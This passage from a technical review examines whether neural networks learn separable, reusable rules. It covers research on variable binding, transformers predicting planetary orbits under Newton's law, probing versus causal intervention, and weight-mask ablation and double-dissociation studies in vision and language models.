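Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for rules over variables. One version used different MLP weights at each position, and another used the same projection for attention's queries, keys and values. With a vocabulary of 10,000, both still had flip rates of 100%. A version that replaced attention's usual comparison of tokens with a small learned network averaged about 90%. A plain multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

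This is evidence against the view that only an architecture with built-in operations over variables can learn such a mechanism. It does not fully answer Marcus's argument about copying binary digits, which concerned networks with separate input weights for each digit. Li and Webb's perceptron used one table of token codes for every position, and its training included every token in the vocabulary. The experiment therefore did not test the network on an unseen token, the equivalent of "blicket".

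The effect of diversity also appeared in a task about matching names to attributes. For example, the answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Li and Webb swapped the internal marker for the first pair with the marker for the second and counted how often the answer changed to the other person's attribute. It changed 23% of the time with five tokens and close to 100% of the time with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token served only as a name or only as an attribute. A plain multilayer perceptron again reached 100%.

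These swaps show that the networks can reuse a representation of a role, but swapping changes the value of a variable and leaves the rules as they were. The network had already learned in training what to do after ABA and after ABB, and the swap selects between the two. Li and Webb did not remove the ABA rule and check whether the network still completed ABB patterns, which would have tested whether the rules are separable. They also did not try to make the network respond to every ABA pattern in a new way without retraining it on ABB, which would have tested whether a rule can be revised.

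### Predicting planets

Planetary motion allows a different comparison, because two kinds of knowledge can produce the same forecast. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the two bodies:

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

Newton's law gives the gravitational force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network can predict the planet's path by extending its elliptical orbit or by calculating this force. Newton's law is more reusable than the ellipse because it also applies to cannonballs and tides.

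Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each giving the coordinates of the planets and star in a different solar system at regular intervals. The transformer learned to predict the next coordinates. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the coordinates (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

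Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. They reasoned that a network with the right model of a domain should generalise from a few examples of any new task that depends on that model. The probe fine-tunes copies of the network on many small invented tasks and examines how the copies answer on inputs outside the training examples.

One of their simpler domains is a walk along a line of five positions. Starting at position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. Each invented task assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random, and a copy of the network learns the task from 100 examples. Across 100 tasks, two measures compare the copies' answers:

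- **R-IB**, the bias towards respecting state, is high when the copies give the same answer for sequences that end in the same state.
- **D-IB**, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high when, across the tasks, they often give different answers for sequences that end in different states.

Both measures are necessary because a network that always output 0 would respect state perfectly but never distinguish one state from another. Vafa and colleagues report both on a scale where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is uninformative.

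The transformer always predicted a legal move on the five-position line, but its R-IB was only 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, with an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This fits their training, because predicting a legal move requires information about which moves are legal, but not about where every piece is.

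Training can teach a network something reusable even if the network scores low on this probe. An Othello transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the two measures, no worse than the pretrained one. But pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, deciding which colour had more pieces on the board.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

Planets have continuous positions and velocities, so Vafa and colleagues could not sort the inputs into identical and different states. They instead compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the copies had to generalise, they often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

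Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force itself. In a test on our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the network predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 varied two-body systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the predictions. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies:

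| Data | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m1 × m2 / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m1)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance, and none includes both masses. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to predictions based on the true state, it found the correct law in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions were good enough.

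Vafa and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one function, and a formula search can return very different formulas when no short one fits. The table therefore does not show that the network stores five laws. The safer conclusion is that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other simple law that held across the samples.

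The task also required each planet's mass, because the force on a planet is proportional to it. The orbits barely revealed this, since a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around their shared centre do reveal how the masses compare. The recovered formula was m1 / e^r, which is still wrong, so the difficulty of inferring planetary masses does not explain the whole failure.

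### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token's vector was random at the start of training, so the network had no initial information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. The vectors preserved the rough layout of space but lost much of the detail. For example, points on a circular orbit fell into four fuzzy clouds.

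To study how such a map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on simple waves. The map improved with more data and fewer bins, with its remaining error approximately following

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × (training tokens)^−1.15 × (number of bins)^1.33

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Lengthening the token vectors beyond about eight numbers did not help. Large networks can therefore have poor variables because of a choice made before training.

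Using continuous coordinates removes the need to learn this map, but it lets errors build up. A small error in one predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and the predicted planet can fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every data size they tried.

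These changes improved the forecasts without producing an accurate representation of the force. That came only when Liu and colleagues reduced the attention window from 100 positions to two. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, Δt was 0.2 and the acceleration at distance 1 was 1. A planet on a circular orbit that has just moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) would next reach (1.02, 0.20) if it continued in a straight line, but the star's pull brings it to (0.98, 0.20). A network given only two positions must compute something equivalent to this correction, while one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead.

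Linear probes found this difference inside the networks:

| Attention window | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The shape variables included the ellipse's long and short axes and the direction it points. The long-window network also made better long-range forecasts, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Kepler's description gave better predictions here than Newton's, so training for accuracy alone did not push the network towards Newton's.

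The short window worked partly because Liu and colleagues had simplified the physics. Every planet in their simulations orbited the same star, so its acceleration depended only on its position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied tenfold, so the same two positions could lead to different third positions depending on the star's mass, and a network given only two positions could not tell which would follow. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can learn how acceleration depends on distance, but it does not test whether a network can learn how force depends on mass.

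### Missing rule, poor variables or a misleading test

Liu and colleagues argue that the poor spatial map prevented the network from learning Newton's law, because it could not calculate distances reliably without an accurate map. This probably contributed to the failure but cannot fully explain it. The original network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have recovered detail that a linear probe could not find in the token vectors. More importantly, the long-window network received exact coordinates and still represented the ellipse better than the force, so having good variables was not enough for it to learn the intended rule.

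Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning test. They repeated the orbit experiment and first read the force from the pretrained network without changing its weights. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, a linear probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe that received only the raw coordinates. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation fell to 0.05. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65.

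The fine-tuned network also showed signs of damage. Its deeper layers had changed most, and their representations of speed and distance had become weaker. The fine-tuning data contained only one stellar mass, so the network could fit the data without keeping what it had learned about other stars. On this account, the force was available in the network after pretraining, and the fine-tuning used to measure it erased it.

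This is good evidence that failing a fine-tuning test does not prove a network lacks the information. It fits Le Priol and colleagues' finding that the speed of adaptation depends on how far the parameters must move. But it does not fully explain the wrong formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied stellar masses, not on the narrow solar-system data. The frozen network's force was also only approximate. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and the formula recovered from it contained a 1/r² term plus another term that depended on distance and the star's mass.

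*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows that better variables can improve the result even when the test involves fine-tuning the whole network. The standard transformer predicted absolute positions. Another version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and was also pretrained to predict how its own representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned both on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

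| Test | Standard network | Relative positions and temporal training |
|---|---|---|
| Original orbits | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated orbits | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The fine-tuned networks received no further training for the last two tests. Gravity always points towards the star, however heavy the star is, so a network that applied the rule correctly would have scored 1 in every row. The second network kept its advantage after the changes, but its predictions became worse. Each network was pretrained only once, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

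The same study found that networks with more accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Angular momentum, a quantity that combines a planet's mass, position and velocity, stays constant along an orbit. Training the standard network to also report angular momentum cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14, although the network did not use the reported value when forecasting. Another version, which calculated how bodies moved relative to one another, had a forecast error of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the relative-position network. But the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more, by 0.61 compared with 0.45 on the study's scale.

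All three explanations therefore have some support. The binned coordinates made distance harder to represent, full fine-tuning destroyed some information, and accurate forecasting did not require Newton's law. The evidence is strongest against a reusable rule. If part of the pretrained network accurately computed the force for any star and planet, a small change at that part's output should have been enough for the new task. Fine-tuning only the last layer is close to such a change, but it did worse than the probe and far worse than a correct law would have. This does not rule out an approximate force calculation that works within the forecasting task but is hard to use elsewhere.

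Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, which the original network had failed, on their short-window network. Its nearly perfect force score does not show whether the network would have passed the probe.

### From a decodable force to a revisable rule

A model can represent the current state accurately and still predict the next one badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) simulated a cart that moves back and forth to swing a pole upright. They gave the controller the system's exact state and a perfect model of how that state would change, then added noise to the model's predictions without altering the representation of the current state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly (R² = 1), but the model's forecasts and the controller's performance deteriorated. The probes could not detect the problem because they tested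 only the representation of the current state, not the rule for predicting the next one.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a similar gap in TD-MPC2, a system that learns a model of its environment along with parts that estimate rewards and choose actions. Some versions trained on images controlled a pendulum or cart well even though their models made poor forecasts. When the researchers removed the other parts and planned with the learned model alone, versions with accurate models did as well as before. Those with poor models did much worse, because their success had depended partly on the other parts compensating for the model.

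A force is harder to dismiss than a position, because it is a result of the rule rather than one of its inputs. But a probe may be able to calculate it. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

acceleration = (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt²

If a network's activations contain the predicted next position and the last two positions, a linear probe can obtain each component of the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network did not compute the acceleration to make its forecast. This possibility does not explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because their probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a simple sum of positions. The long-window network's lower score also suggests that accurate forecasts do not automatically make the force easy to recover.

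A researcher could test whether the forecast depends on the force by changing the force inside the network. In the circular orbit above, doubling the acceleration should move the next predicted position from (0.98, 0.20) to (0.94, 0.20). If the forecast did not change, the network was not using the force the probe found. None of the four orbit studies ran this test.

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, came closer with a law from radar. When a person walks towards a radar, the frequency of the reflected signal shifts by 2v/λ, where v is the person's speed towards the radar and λ is the signal's wavelength. Chen and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to turn recordings of body movements into radar signals, without receiving the speed or the frequency shift as labels. They altered the recordings to change the speed towards the radar by a chosen factor, without changing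 any sideways movement. According to the law, the frequency shift should change by the same factor.

They then used activation patching to find which parts of the network produced this response. Passing the altered activations through half of its 18 attention heads and MLPs recovered 91% of the network's agreement with the law. Their definition also required the agreement to break down when the altered activations passed only through the other half. This is evidence, which a probe alone could not provide, that the network used those parts to respond to speed. But half the network is a large share for one simple law, and the experiment did not test whether the same parts also did other work. It therefore does not show that someone could remove the law without damaging anything else.

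Changing the speed does not show that the law can be revised either, because it changes a variable and leaves the relation between speed and frequency the same. A radar with half the wavelength would double every frequency shift, so a revision would have to change the network's response at every speed without changing how it handles body shape and sideways movement.

For gravity, a revision might replace the inverse-square law with an inverse-cube law. In Liu and colleagues' units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1, so a test at that distance would not distinguish them. The change should lower the acceleration from 1/4 to 1/8 at distance 2 and raise it from 4 to 8 at distance 1/2. Halving the force that a probe had found would therefore give the correct result at distance 2 but not at distances 1 or 1/2. Changing the law requires access to the calculation that turns distance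 into force. The later editing experiment with an implanted inverse-cube law is an attempt to reach that calculation.

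## Ablation studies: can one function be removed while another is kept?

Ablating part of a network may remove an ability even if that part is not specific to it. The damage may have weakened the whole network, and that ability may have been the most fragile. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, and their standard solution is to look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another region does the reverse. General weakness cannot easily explain both results, because it should impair the harder task more in both cases.

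The ablation test suits functions that don't depend on each other's output. In the stepwise shop-bill network, ablating the part that calculates the tax leaves the price correct, but ablating the part that calculates the price also makes the tax wrong, because the network calculates the tax from the price. The two rules are separate, yet they fail the test unless the researcher patches the correct price back in.

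A network can also show a double dissociation without having learned any rule. Suppose it has memorised a table of taxes for 500 prices in one block of weights and a table of delivery charges in another. Ablating either block would remove that block's function and leave the other intact. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two functions are separable. It does not show that either part encodes a relation between variables, that other tasks use the same part, or that someone could edit the part to make the network apply a new tax law.

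### Finding a function's weights with a mask

Before researchers can ablate a function, they have to find the weights that carry it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with a differentiable weight mask. They first trained a network normally and froze its weights. They then gave every weight its own adjustable number, l, which sets the chance of keeping that weight:

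chance of keeping the weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

masked weight = weight × b, where b is 1 (keep) or 0 (delete)

Each weight starts with a 0.9 chance of being kept. At each training step, the program draws the 1s and 0s at random, runs the masked network on examples of a single task and adjusts the l values to reduce its errors. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the program calculates the adjustments as if the switch were smooth. A penalty pushes every weight towards deletion unless the task needs it. The final mask keeps the weights whose chance is above one half. The ablation inverts this mask, deleting those weights and keeping the rest.

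Csordás and colleagues tested specialisation and reuse separately. To test specialisation, they trained a network to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input indicating the operation. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which should encourage the network to share weights between them. But the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

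When only the weights for one operation remained, a feedforward network (one without loops) tended to perform that operation even when the input named the other. An LSTM tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks have some tendency to specialise, though perhaps not enough to protect one operation while the network learns something new for the other.

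### The same addition, learned twice

The reuse test gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and asked for a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each sum had its own input and output neurons, but one adder could have served both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after different deletions:

| Weights left in the network | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
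|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| All except those for c + d | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a clear double dissociation, but between two uses of the same rule. The networks had learned addition twice, so the rule was separable but not reusable, like the tax rule with one copy for food and another for furniture. Csordás and colleagues had tried to make sharing easy by giving the feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time. They did the same in a second version of the LSTM experiment and got almost identical results.

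They saw similar duplication when a network learned a series of tasks with handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so the network could have learned a new first layer to undo the shuffling and kept the later layers the same. It mostly used fresh weights for each new task instead, and shared old ones only when it ran short of free weights.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send the results to different outputs. Ordinary weights transform information whenever they move it, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different formats. Networks with modules fixed by design often have a separate mechanism for routing. Li and Webb's networks used the same token codes at every position, which also solved part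 of the problem in advance and may help explain why they shared a representation of roles so readily.

A further experiment used SCAN, a set of commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a set in which "jump" never appeared with other words. That set still included commands such as "walk twice", so the networks still needed the rule for "twice". The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and the LSTM's mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues infer that the original networks used special weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules governed them all.

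That inference is weaker than the one from double addition, because training a mask is a kind of learning. The mask was trained on the narrower set of commands with a penalty for keeping weights, so training may have reduced a general rule to a shortcut that was good enough for those commands.

### Tasks made of two subroutines

In the arithmetic experiments, the training data had separate examples of each function. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network also forms a separate part for each function when it only has to solve a task that combines them. In one of their tasks, the network had to recognise pictures in which one shape is inside another and the two are touching. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or match whole pictures to learned templates. They call the first kind of solution structural compositionality.

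Researchers trained a mask to find a subnetwork for one subroutine, deleted that subnetwork, and tested the remaining network on both subroutines. If the network had a separate part for each subroutine, deleting the part for "inside" should leave it able to recognise "touching".

Across several vision and language tasks, deleting one subroutine often left the other intact. Results were mixed for a task that combined the number of shapes with whether they touched. Lepori and colleagues analysed each task separately and gave no overall success rate. Pretraining on general text made the separation more consistent in language models.

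This finding is relevant to the difference between the stepwise and direct shop-bill networks because it suggests that networks can form intermediate parts without being trained on each one, at least when each part computes the answer to a simple question about a picture or sentence. However, Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that produced the largest gap between the two subroutines after ablation. This is a sensible way to look for a separation, but it means the results are a best case.

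### Could the mask create the subnetwork?

Deleting weights changes what a network computes, so a search over possible deletions may produce a function that the intact network never used. Suppose the tax rate is always 10%, and a network finds the total by multiplying the price by 1.1, without calculating the tax separately. It does this through four parallel connections with weights of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. Deleting the last two leaves a combined weight of 0.1, so the network now outputs the tax, which the intact network never calculated.

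A mask trained to output the tax can keep the first two connections, because 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For the notebooks priced at 12, the masked network gives the correct tax of 1.20. The inverted mask keeps the other two connections, 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so it gives the price of 12. The two masks produce a tax subnetwork, a price subnetwork and a perfect double dissociation, even though the original network only multiplied by 1.1. A real network has many more weights and therefore many more such combinations.

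Csordás and colleagues addressed part of this problem by allowing the mask only to keep or delete weights, because a mask that could also rescale them might build a new function more easily. But the example shows that deletion alone can be enough to build one. Lepori and colleagues repeated their search on networks with random weights and did not find the same pattern, so their method cannot build separate subroutines out of just any weights. This is a useful control, but a trained network already computes quantities, such as the price in the example, that make it easier for the search to build a subroutine than it would be with random weights.

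A stricter control would search for a function that the network was not trained to compute. The four connections can also produce a tax of 20%, because −0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2, although no bill in the training data had that rate. If a search finds the 20% tax as easily as the 10% tax, finding the 10% tax is weak evidence about how the network works.

### Separate subspaces in mixed neurons

Masks on weights and ablations of neurons both assume that a function has its own weights or neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested three versions of modularity, each less strict than the one before. A network with two functions, whose activations are a and b, and only two neurons shows the difference:

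- **Unit modularity:** one neuron carries a and the other carries b, so ablating a neuron removes one function.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** one neuron carries a + b and the other a − b. Ablating either neuron damages both functions, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them.
- **Linear modularity:** one neuron carries a and the other a + b. No rotation separates the functions, but subtracting the first neuron from the second recovers b. The directions that carry the two functions are not at right angles.

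Saha and colleagues learned a map that divides a network's activations into one subspace for each function and a residual for everything else. To ablate a function, they applied the map, set that function's subspace to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations. They did this at every time step in recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry activations forward. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

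index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

In one task, networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue saying which to report. Accuracy started at 87.2% for both. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, while ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28 (a negative result would count as zero). Guessing would be right half the time, so if each ablation destroyed one ability and left the other intact, the index would be about 0.37. Individual neurons and rotations gave indices near zero.

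In the same networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a variable even when the network barely depends on it. The separation between motion and colour was also incomplete. Ablating the residual reduced accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so both decisions relied on something outside their own subspaces.

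The main test used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared a task that required a response in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that required choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier work had found specialised neurons in networks that used the softplus activation function, whose outputs are always positive, but not in networks that used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The new indices were:

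| Level of modularity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network therefore had separable functions that ablating neurons could not reveal. About 30% of its neurons looked specialised from their activity, but ablating the neurons that seemed specialised for one task harmed the other task just as much. The softplus network scored slightly lower with linear maps than with rotations, which must be due to an imperfect search, because every rotation is also a linear map.

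These two tasks have no computation in common. Saha and colleagues also paired the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with versions that added a delay or a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was no higher than about 0.05. This may be a sign of reuse, because all three tasks involve the same comparison, and one set of weights may perform it in each. But failing to separate two functions does not prove that they share a part. The relevant stimuli also arrived through the same input neurons, and the results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks share weights in that case. The 11 tasks included the same comparison on a different set of input neurons. Testing that pair would have matched the double-addition test more closely, but Saha and colleagues did not report it.

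### Controls against a map that invents the separation

Like a mask, a flexible map could create a separation. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten of the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps learned after shuffling the correct answers averaged 0.01. In a vision model, shuffling the labels also removed the separation.

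With stylised pictures of handwritten digits, the same procedure separated a picture's content from its style, but not from the digit's category. That is the right result, because content and category cannot be independent. Knowing exactly what a picture shows also reveals which digit it is.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the double dissociations. Saha and colleagues also left the network's weights unchanged and measured the network's own answers on new trials, whereas a trained mask turns the network into a different one. But none of the controls tested for a specific function that the network could support but had no reason to learn, like the 20% tax. They also saved the version of each map that did best on an approximate measure of selective damage, so these scores, too, are closer to a best case than to an average.

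The tests on vision and language models mainly measured retrieval, although the study's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating under ablation. For each image, Saha and colleagues looked up its nearest neighbours in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace, and neighbours in the content subspace were five times as likely to share its content. Dividing up individual neurons gave almost no advantage for either style or content. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, showed little separation even with the most flexible maps.

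In the language models, one subspace was better for finding sentences with the same grammatical template, and the other was better for finding paraphrases. These results show that the models represent two kinds of information in largely different directions. Saha and colleagues have yet to test whether a model could still use one kind after the other was removed, which they list as a next step. Style and content are also properties of an image, so separating them is closer to separating two variables than two rules.

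### Damage near a decision boundary

Lee and colleagues' warning about inputs near the decision boundary, the border between two classes, also applies to ablation. After an ablation, a classifier may still recognise typical sports articles but start to misclassify articles about the business of sport. Lee and colleagues therefore concentrated on inputs near the boundary, which they identified by the gap between the classifier's two highest scores.

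They call a network decompositional if it can be split into components that are distinct and together preserve its decisions near the boundary. In their experiments, each component recognised one class. They froze the original weights and trained a mask over neurons or channels for each class, then combined the masked components into a new classifier. To pass, it had to meet three conditions:

- It disagreed with the original on no more than 10% of the fifth of inputs closest to the boundary.
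- No two components had more than 50% overlap, measured as the units they shared divided by all the units either used.
- Every component left out at least 30% of the original network.

The small language transformer BERT-small passed on DBPedia, a dataset of text in 14 categories. The combined classifier disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the difficult inputs, and the highest overlap was 36%. BERT-small failed on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, with 21.3% disagreement. ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

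Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are easier to decompose than vision models because they keep information about each class in fewer, more specific parts. The evidence for this is weak, since BERT passed the test on only one of two datasets and the vision models were tested on a different task. A fair comparison would need tasks of similar difficulty with similar numbers of classes.

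The study is more convincing about the need to test both decisions and overlap. One pruning method, which deleted individual weights, disagreed with the original BERT on only 1% of the difficult DBPedia inputs, but its 14 components were almost the same network, overlapping by up to 99%. In the vision models, too, the components were nearly identical when the decisions were preserved.

Csordás and colleagues had found more encouraging results in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting the weights used only for one class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and did little harm to the others. The two findings are compatible because a network can have some weights that only the aeroplane class needs and still rely on many shared features to tell aeroplanes from birds. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the aeroplane weights, the network often mistook aeroplanes for birds and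 ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

### Broad abilities in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for double dissociations in six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

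Their method doesn't train a mask. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron in the MLPs, Han and colleagues estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation on one prompt replaced its activation on the other:

estimated effect = change in activation × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

One study used attribution patching, a quick approximation to patching each neuron in turn, to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The selected sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

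They then ablated one task's selected neurons, by giving them their activations from the alternative prompts, and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the second task came from the same domain and by 2.5% when it came from a different one:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Average drop on other tasks in that domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
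|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The selectivity held in both directions between domains, as a double dissociation requires. The objection about masks applies much less here because the method scored neurons one at a time and did not search for the combination that gave the cleanest split. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results.

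The domains also differ in vocabulary, so the neurons might have responded to words about people or objects and not to the reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning. When they controlled directly for how similar the prompts were in meaning, some of the overlap also remained unexplained. The divisions among kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on a model being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

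This is good evidence that large language models have separable abilities, but a domain is much broader than a rule. Formal reasoning, for example, includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. The large drops within domains suggest that related tasks rely on some of the same neurons, which would be a form of reuse. A single rule is also harder to remove, because ablating the neurons selected for one formal task damaged the model's performance on others. A more selective ablation might target only the neurons that no other task in the domain shares, but even if it impaired only one task, it wouldn't show whether those neurons held a general rule or a collection of special cases.

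## Rules picked up from a prompt: interventions inside language models

Large language models can pick up a rule, such as the ABA or ABB pattern that Li and Webb used, from a few examples in a prompt and apply it without any change to their weights. Researchers can change the rule by rearranging a few words in the prompt, then look for the activations that change with it. This allows much finer tests than ablating the neurons for a whole domain such as formal reasoning.

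### A worked pair of prompts

What activation patching can show depends on how the prompts for the two runs differ. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed pairs that separate a word's role in a pattern from the word itself. With everyday words in place of their random tokens, one pair looks like this:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
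|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ABA) | cup key cup | hat pen hat | map jar | map |
| 2 (ABB) | key cup cup | pen hat hat | jar map | map |

The examples end with the same words in both prompts, "cup" and "hat", and both prompts have the same answer, "map". The researchers run prompt 2 and save the activations at "cup" and "hat". They then run prompt 1 and replace its activations at the same two places with the saved ones. If the activations carry only the words, the answer should stay "map". If they carry the words' roles, the model should treat prompt 1 as an ABB pattern and answer "jar", which is wrong for both prompts.

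Yang and colleagues measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

patching score = (jar − map) after the patch − (jar − map) before it

Suppose "jar" starts with a logit of 9 and "map" with 12, and the patch changes these to 11 and 10. The score is then 1 − (−3) = 4. A patch that only narrows the gap also has a positive score, even though the answer stays the same.

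A second kind of pair keeps the rule and swaps the last two words, so "map jar" becomes "jar map" and the right answer changes from "map" to "jar". Patching between these prompts should affect the parts that carry the word itself but not those that carry its role.

### Three kinds of attention head

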